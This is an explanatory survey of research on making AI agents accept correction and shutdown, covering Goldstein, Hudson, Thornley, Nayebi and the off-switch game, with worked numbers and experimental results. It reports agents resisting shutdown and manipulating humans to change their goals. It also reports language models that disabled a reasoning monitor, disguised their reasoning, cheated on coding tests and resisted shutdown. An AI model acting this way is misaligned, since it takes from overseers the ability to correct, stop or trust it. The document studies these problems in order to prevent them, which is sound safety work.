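The agent accepts the new goal only if it trusts the humans to give it the goal they promise, and if that goal assigns high enough utilities. If each staple were worth 1 instead of 10, switching would be worth 500 and the agent would refuse. It accepts only if a staple is worth more than 3. Yet multiplying all the utilities in a goal by the same positive number doesn't change what an agent with that goal would do. So whether the agent accepts a correction depends on a choice of scale that doesn't affect how it behaves afterward.

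The choice of scale also gives the agent a reason to influence which goal it gets. If it could keep making paperclips but value each one at 10, it would average 1,000 and 10,000 to get 5,500, twice the value of accepting the staple goal. Goldstein warns that the agent may spend its time looking for ways to raise its own utilities, or manipulate humans into raising them.

One remedy is to give less weight to goals with higher utilities. In the staple example, the agent is indifferent to switching if its future goal has a weight of 1/9. If each staple were worth 100, the weight would have to be 1/99. But the weight that makes the agent indifferent depends on how many staples it expects to make. With a fixed weight of 1/9, an agent that expected to make 600 staples would value switching at about 1,111 and try to bring it about, while one that expected to make 400 would value it at about 889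 and resist.

Goldstein thinks this approach could be more general than utility indifference, which needs a new correction for each new goal. Hudson's corrigibility transformation is also meant to work for nearly any goal, but it changes the reward the agent predicts.

Goldstein's other remedy is to have the agent count its future goals only when it evaluates actions that take little effort, measured by the computing power they use. Accepting an offer from the humans takes little effort, so the agent averages its present and future goals and accepts. A long campaign of manipulation takes more effort, so the agent judges it by its present goal alone and has no reason to start it.

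The agent might still manipulate people in small ways. With equal weights, an easy action that raised the chance of getting the staple goal by one percentage point would be worth 0.01 × (2,750 − 1,000) = 17.5, so the agent would give up 17 paperclips for it. Goldstein suggests combining the two remedies, so that even a small loss outweighs the gain. The agent could also take a series of easy actions that add up to a difficult plan it would have rejected as a whole. And measuring effort doesn't help if the agent can find an easy way to rewrite its own goal.

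## Can a reward built on self-prediction make an AI accept correction?

A realistic agent resists correction because it predicts that a corrected version of itself would do less for its present goal. Hudson keeps this kind of prediction but changes the reward. Whether or not the agent accepts a correction, it gets the reward it would have earned by refusing every correction, and it gets a small bonus if it accepts, so it gains nothing by refusing.

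Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has a task worth 10 and a 50% chance of receiving a shutdown request before it finishes. If it shuts down, it earns nothing. It can refuse the request at no cost. It can also unplug the receiver beforehand, which takes time and lowers the value of the task to 8. With a bonus of 0.1, the rewards are:

| What the robot does | Original reward | Hudson's reward |
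|---|---|---|
| Does the task, refuses requests | 10 | 10 |
| Does the task, accepts requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Unplugs first, refuses requests | 8 | 8 |
| Unplugs first, accepts requests | 8 | 8.1 |

Under the original reward, the robot does the task and refuses to shut down. If the designers take away its ability to refuse, it unplugs the receiver, because that gives it a reward of 8 instead of 5. If they give it a reward of 20 for shutting down, it tries to provoke a shutdown request. Under Hudson's reward, it does the task and shuts down if asked.

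### Building the reward

Hudson calls any change to the agent's goal an update and counts shutdown as one. The design covers only updates that arrive through channels the designers have approved. It has five steps:

1. Let the agent refuse updates at no cost. Every action now has two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them.
2. Make the agent care only about its reward for the present step, and set that reward equal to the action's Q-value under the original goal. The agent chooses as it did before, because the Q-value already includes the future.
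3. Give both versions of an action the Q-value of the version that refuses.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.
5. Pay the reward after the agent has chosen an action but before it carries the action out.

The reward for an action is therefore

Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates.

After the first step, the agent has no reason to give anything up to prevent a request, since it could refuse the request later without losing anything. The third step removes the advantage of refusing.

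Both versions of an action share one Q-value, so an error in that prediction can't make the robot refuse, but it can still lead to the wrong action. For example, if the robot underestimated the value of doing the task by more than 2, it would unplug the receiver.

### Whose future does the prediction describe?

A Q-value depends on what the agent does later. Computing it from what this agent will really do would make the reward circular again, because the agent's later choices depend on its reward, which would depend on a prediction of those choices. Ordinary planning is guaranteed exactly one solution only because its rewards don't depend on the agent's policy, so that guarantee would be lost.

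Hudson instead calculates the Q-value as if the agent will follow the best policy for its original goal from the next step on. Designers can define that policy without mentioning the new reward. The policy is a wrong forecast of the real agent's behavior, because the real agent will accept updates.

The wrong forecast also keeps the robot from unplugging the receiver. Suppose the request can arrive only at the next step. If the robot accurately forecast that it would then accept the request, going ahead with the task would score 5.1 and unplugging the receiver now would score 8.1. With Hudson's forecast, the imagined robot refuses at the next step too, so going ahead again scores 10.1 and unplugging scores 8.1. This design would therefore fail with the accurate self-prediction that utility indifference needs.

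### Goals that refer to goals

The definition of the best policy for the original goal is also circular. In Hudson's model, the state of the world includes the agent's goal, which can change, so the best policy for each goal depends on what the agent would do under the others. Hudson defines optimality as an equilibrium in which each possible goal has a policy that is best by that goal, given that the agent will follow the new goal's policy after any change.

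There can be more than one equilibrium. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can either make one at each step or switch to wanting staples, and an agent that wants staples can either make one or switch to wanting paperclips. At every switch, a visitor hands over three paperclips and three staples. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping a goal forever is worth 10. If the other version would keep its goal, switching is worth 3, so both versions keep their goals. If the other version would switch straight back, switching is worth 30, so both versions keep switching. Hudson's theorems hold for any equilibrium, so they require one to exist but not to be unique.

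Another difficulty is that a reward function takes the state as input, and the state contains a reward function. For example, a reward function could return 1 if the agent's reward function would return 0 in the same situation, and return 0 otherwise. If the agent's reward function is this same function, it should return 1 if it returns 0, and 0 if it returns 1, which is the same contradiction as in the program Contrary.

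Hudson describes two ways to exclude such functions. The first uses a reward function's physical form as the input, such as the list of numbers a computer stores for it, and allows only functions that have such a form. This excludes the contradictory function because no list of numbers could produce the rewards its definition requires. The second builds reward functions in layers. Functions in the bottom layer depend only on the rest of the world, while those in the next layer can also take reward functions as input. Each reward function they take as input is represented by one from the bottom layer, so no function takes itself as input.

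### What the transformation achieves

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that the goal would survive approved updates never changes which actions are best. The robot's original goal fails this test when the robot can't refuse updates, because the robot unplugs the receiver only if it lacks the guarantee. The transformed goal passes because its reward is already calculated as if updates had no effect.

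Hudson proves this for any original goal that assigns no value to having a particular goal. Until the first request arrives, the transformed agent also achieves the original goal as well as an agent that still has it. Assuming updates never take effect, no other corrigible goal leads to better results as measured by the original goal. The agent also has no reason to stop people from interrupting an action partway through, which matters if the action is dangerous.

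The agent may still do damage before anyone asks it to stop. Hudson recommends combining the design with research on making agents cautious.

### Two gridworlds

Hudson tested the design on small neural networks that move around a grid. In the first test, an agent gets a reward of 32 for reaching a target. It has to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of sending a shutdown signal. The agent can refuse the signal that comes through an approved channel, but not the other, which is unapproved. Each signal has a button that disables it. The agent should disable the unapproved signal, leave the approved one working, and shut down if that signal arrives.

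Hudson trained 64 agents with each of five methods. Every agent trained first on 512 runs in which the agent refused to shut down, then on 1,024 runs of its own. The table shows the percentage of agents that showed each behavior when both tiles were active.

| Training | Disabled the approved signal | Refused it | Accepted shutdown | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | 78.1 | 6.3 | 87.5 |
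| Reward of 2 for shutting down | 10.9 | 78.1 | 6.3 | 85.9 |
| Reward of 128 for shutting down | 10.9 | 75.0 | 9.4 | 85.9 |
| No ability to refuse | 62.5 | 0 | 0 | 48.4 |
| Hudson's transformation | 3.1 | 0 | 89.1 | 10.9 |

At most about 90% could accept correction, because the signal arrives only 90% of the time. When the approved tile was switched off, every transformed agent reached the target.

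The comparison with a reward of 128 is weaker than it looks. That reward is four times as large as the one for reaching the target, so an agent that had learned to maximize its reward would have shut down when asked. Fewer than one in ten agents did, apparently because they hadn't trained long enough to unlearn their initial refusals. The result therefore doesn't show how agents would behave under such a reward after enough training. Hudson points out that the best behavior under it would be to step back onto the tile until a signal came, which no agent learned to do.

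In the second test, agents collect ripe and unripe fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision has a 90% chance of sending an update, which makes the agent collect only ripe fruit from then on. The agent should neither avoid supervised fruit nor seek it out, and it should accept the update.

Where fruit was plentiful, standard agents accepted updates about 5% of the time. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit, picking 0.3 per run compared with 7.8 for standard agents. Agents given a large reward for updates accepted them 96% of the time, compared with 98% for agents with the transformation. Where fruit was scarce, the rates were 74% and 95%. Agents with the large reward also tended to walk past ripe fruit to look for supervised fruit.

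### A test with language models

The August 2026 version of Hudson's paper adds a test on three language models. Each had to write code for 64 problems whose tests it could pass only by cheating. A second model monitored its reasoning, and each tested model was warned in its prompt that it would be shut down if the monitor noticed an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, and they tried to disguise their reasoning in 17% of the cases where they cheated. When the prompt described the transformed goal, these figures fell to 1% and 0.1%. The models still cheated about 92% of the time, as the original goal required.

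The prompt contained no Q-values or bonus. It told the models to think and write as though they were going to disable the monitor, but not to disable it. The drop from 73% to 1% may therefore show only that the models follow a direct instruction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A plain instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, though Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. The drop in disguised reasoning is better evidence for Hudson, because the prompt removed the reason for disguises without forbidding them.

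*ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to test such designs on more ordinary work. It inserts a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks. The agent can check that the request is genuine before it decides whether to stop. Because the same recordings work for different models, researchers can use them to compare methods of reducing resistance to shutdown.

### What free refusal requires

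The robot leaves the receiver alone only because refusing a request lowers its score less than unplugging does. If a request were certain and refusing it lost the robot 3 points, doing the task would score 7.1 and unplugging would score 8.1. Unplugging must also lower the score. If it saved electricity worth 3 points, it would score 11.1, and the robot would disable its receiver as a side effect of saving power. Hudson advises building update channels so that disrupting them always lowers the score at least a little.

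The agent must also learn what would happen if it refused an update, although a well-trained agent never refuses. Hudson points out that accepting and refusing lead to the same results whenever no update arrives, so the agent can learn most of what it needs while accepting. To learn the rest, it must sometimes ignore an update request and continue during training, even if its designers want an AI that always stops when asked.

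### When others react to the goal

Hudson's performance results assume that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on which goal it has. People who know how an agent works may break this assumption. For instance, a client who dislikes interruptions might hire only robots that refuse to shut down, so the transformed robot would earn less than the original.

Hudson expects the opposite effect to be more common, because people will probably cooperate more readily with an agent they can correct. The proof that the transformed goal is corrigible doesn't depend on the assumption. But Hudson acknowledges that when others react to an agent's goal, having that goal may not be the best way to achieve it. Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty.

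### Where does a successor begin?

The basic design gives the agent no reason to build helpers that accept updates. The construction agent described earlier would still omit the stopping routine from its machines to save a little time.

Hudson's extension also lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of its helpers and successors, and again scores it as if it had refused. The agent then loses nothing by building helpers that accept updates. The extension also penalizes it for building any that don't accept them, by more than the greatest possible difference between two Q-values.

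To apply the penalty, the designers need a list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson suggests starting with training a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible, but doesn't try to define what counts as creating an agent. The software for the construction machines wouldn't be on that list.

### Predictions that change the choice

Nobody can write down exact Q-values for a complicated world. In Hudson's experiments, one part of the neural network, the critic, learns to predict them, and another part, the actor, uses the predictions to choose actions. Training makes the critic more accurate, but it can check only the prediction for the action the actor takes. Suppose the results of doing the task vary much more than those of unplugging the receiver. A critic that wrongly predicted 7 for the task would cause the robot to unplug the receiver. The critic would then score well for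 accuracy, because the results of unplugging are easier to predict, and its error about the task would go undetected.

Hudson's remedy is to train two critics in competition, so that one gains only what the other loses. An action that is easy to predict gives neither critic an advantage, so neither gains by steering the robot toward it.

The actor also gains nothing by tampering with the critic or with its own goal, because tampering takes effect only after the actor has received its reward, and it doesn't care about later rewards. Hudson proves that this holds even if training mistakenly taught the actor to value the reward signal itself, as long as it cares only about the present step. Whether training would produce such a short-sighted actor is an open question, though Hudson thinks it is at least as natural a starting point as one with long-term goals.

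### Agents that ignore how long they will run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes an agent with no preference about when it shuts down. It has preferences between runs of the same length, but never between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so an agent with no preference between two options chooses between them at random.

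In practice, almost any action leaves some chance of each length. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference among them. For example, a customer who would be equally happy with any flavor of ice cream wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a prize wheel that picks the flavor.

Suppose an agent wants only paperclips, and people want to shut it down after its first step. If it resists, it loses one paperclip. The table shows how many paperclips it makes in a run of each length.

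| Action | One step | Two steps | Chance of the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% |

An ordinary agent compares an average of 1.2 paperclips with 1.8, and resists. Thornley's agent ignores the last column and allows shutdown, because that gives it one more paperclip at either length. Thornley derives a further rule from additional conditions for cases where one action is better for short runs and the other for long runs. The agent adds up the expected utility at each length and takes the action with the higher total, as if it couldn't affect how long it runs. Here the totals are 4 for allowing shutdown and 2 for resisting.

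Thornley's agent doesn't need to hold any false beliefs. It can know exactly how its actions affect its chance of being shut down, but it ignores that knowledge when it chooses what to do. Like any planner, it still has to predict what it would achieve in a run of each length, which requires predicting what it would do later. It doesn't have to predict whether it would obey a shutdown request.

The proof that Thornley's agent allows shutdown assumes that resisting would use up some resources. Thornley thinks it almost always would, even if only time and energy. If refusing used none, as in Hudson's case, accepting and refusing would be equally good at every trajectory length, and the agent would choose between them at random.

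To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues reduce the reward for choosing the same run length repeatedly and keep the agent from remembering its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to reinforcement-learning agents and language models. In gridworlds, the agents chose almost evenly among the available lengths and collected nearly as many coins as they could at each length.

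### The price of ignoring the odds

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that longer runs are often better for the agent's users too. In one gridworld, an agent can press a button that extends its run from two steps to five. An agent trained in this way presses it only half the time, no matter how many coins the extra steps would bring. The paper compares this agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. Cullen and colleagues accept that collecting as many coins as possible in a given time isn't the same as being useful in the ordinary sense.

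Thornley gives an example in which the agent behaves even worse. An agent that earns money for its user can work for $1 or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. Working is therefore worth about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but stealing brings in $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down before the next step, so it steals. Thornley replies that the agent also lets people shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That reply is reasonable when the damage is small, but retraining can't undo a catastrophe.

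Hudson objects that such agents treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were a certainty. Suppose people have ordered a shutdown, and the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of continuing. Saving its work is worth 1 whether or not it continues, while starting a new project is worth 3 if it continues and nothing otherwise. The agent adds each option's values across the two outcomes without weighting them by probability. Saving totals 2 and the project totals 3, so it starts the project. Designers can scale the utilities so that the agent acts as if short runs were more likely, but the same scaling would then apply when nobody has ordered a shutdown.

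Thornley criticizes Armstrong's and Holtman's designs because their agents plan as if shutdown will never happen, and so put resources into long-term plans that are unlikely to produce results before shutdown. Hudson's reward has the same effect because it is calculated as if the agent refuses every request.

The two designs differ more on managing the news. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if a later coin toss turns out well. The robot makes good outcomes a larger share of the long runs, which raises the average value of those runs from 2.5 to about 3.3, so the agent builds it. Thornley thinks the problem will be rare in practice, because the agent has to build the robot and give something up for it before the toss. After the toss, the agent would no longer give anything up to resist shutdown.

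Hudson's agent has no reason to manage the news in this way. In Soares and colleagues' coin example, the agent built an arm to press its own button after tails. Hudson's reward is calculated as if the agent will ignore the button, so tails is worth nothing with or without the arm. The agent won't build the arm if doing so would reduce its reward even slightly.

### The off-switch game

Hudson's and Thornley's designs are meant to work even if the agent has the wrong goal. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied an agent that wants what its human partner wants but isn't sure what that is. In their off-switch game, a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

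Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the human values its plan at 10 and a 40% chance that she values it at −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which value is right, waiting for her decision is worth 6 on average, because she will stop the plan if it is bad. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so it is the best option only when e is below 0.4.

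Here the robot has to predict the human, not itself. But if the robot and the human know different things, the human may learn something from seeing the robot wait. Andrew Garber and colleagues found in 2024 that, in that case, giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait.

Hudson objects that the game assumes the hardest part, an agent that already wants what people want. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that a weaker assumption may be enough. An urgent request to shut down is a sign that continuing could be catastrophic, so an agent that cares at least somewhat about people would have a reason to comply.

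### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of the off-switch game but doesn't rely on the agent's uncertainty. The agent has five utilities, in order of importance:

1. waiting for human approval
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding large or irreversible effects
5. doing the task

The agent maximizes a weighted sum in which the safety terms always outweigh the task. Suppose the task utility ranges from −10 to 10 with a weight of 1, and the four safety utilities have weights of 73, 43, 42 and 41. The first safety utility is 1 for waiting and −1 for anything else, so failing to wait lowers the sum by 2 × 73 = 146. The agent could gain at most 84 from the third utility, 41 from the fourth and 20 from the task, for a total of 145, so it always waits.

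The fourth utility needs even less self-prediction than Thornley's design. It compares what the agent expects after its action with what it would expect if it did nothing, such as the chance that someone will be able to switch it off. The agent doesn't have to forecast its own behavior for this baseline, because the baseline assumes that it does nothing. In a game with many rounds, though, it still has to predict its later choices to plan.

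Nayebi also proves that no reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every world where the agent can shut down, tamper with its rewards, or cause a catastrophe that its reward function wrongly scores as good. The result applies to agents that add up rewards over time. Hudson's agent counts only the reward from the present step, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

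One objection to Nayebi's design is that the agent waits because its designers reward waiting above everything else, so it has to ask permission for every action. The design's value also depends on the human overseer the agent asks. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the design's requirements and still do harm on average. To prevent this, the overseer must stop every action she expects to be worse than shutting down, and shutting down must not itself be harmful on average.

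A trained agent would learn the five utilities only approximately. For the one-round game, Nayebi shows that the probability of a failure is at most C × (planning error + 4 × utility error), where C is smaller when the weights leave wider safety margins. If C is 0.3 and both errors are 0.02, the probability of a failure is at most 3%. But the utility error has to be this small in every situation, including those that never came up in training, and tests can't confirm that directly.

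The guarantee also no longer holds if someone hacks the agent. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever break the requirements, since such a program could also solve the halting problem. A program can check whether a modified agent breaks them within a fixed number of steps.
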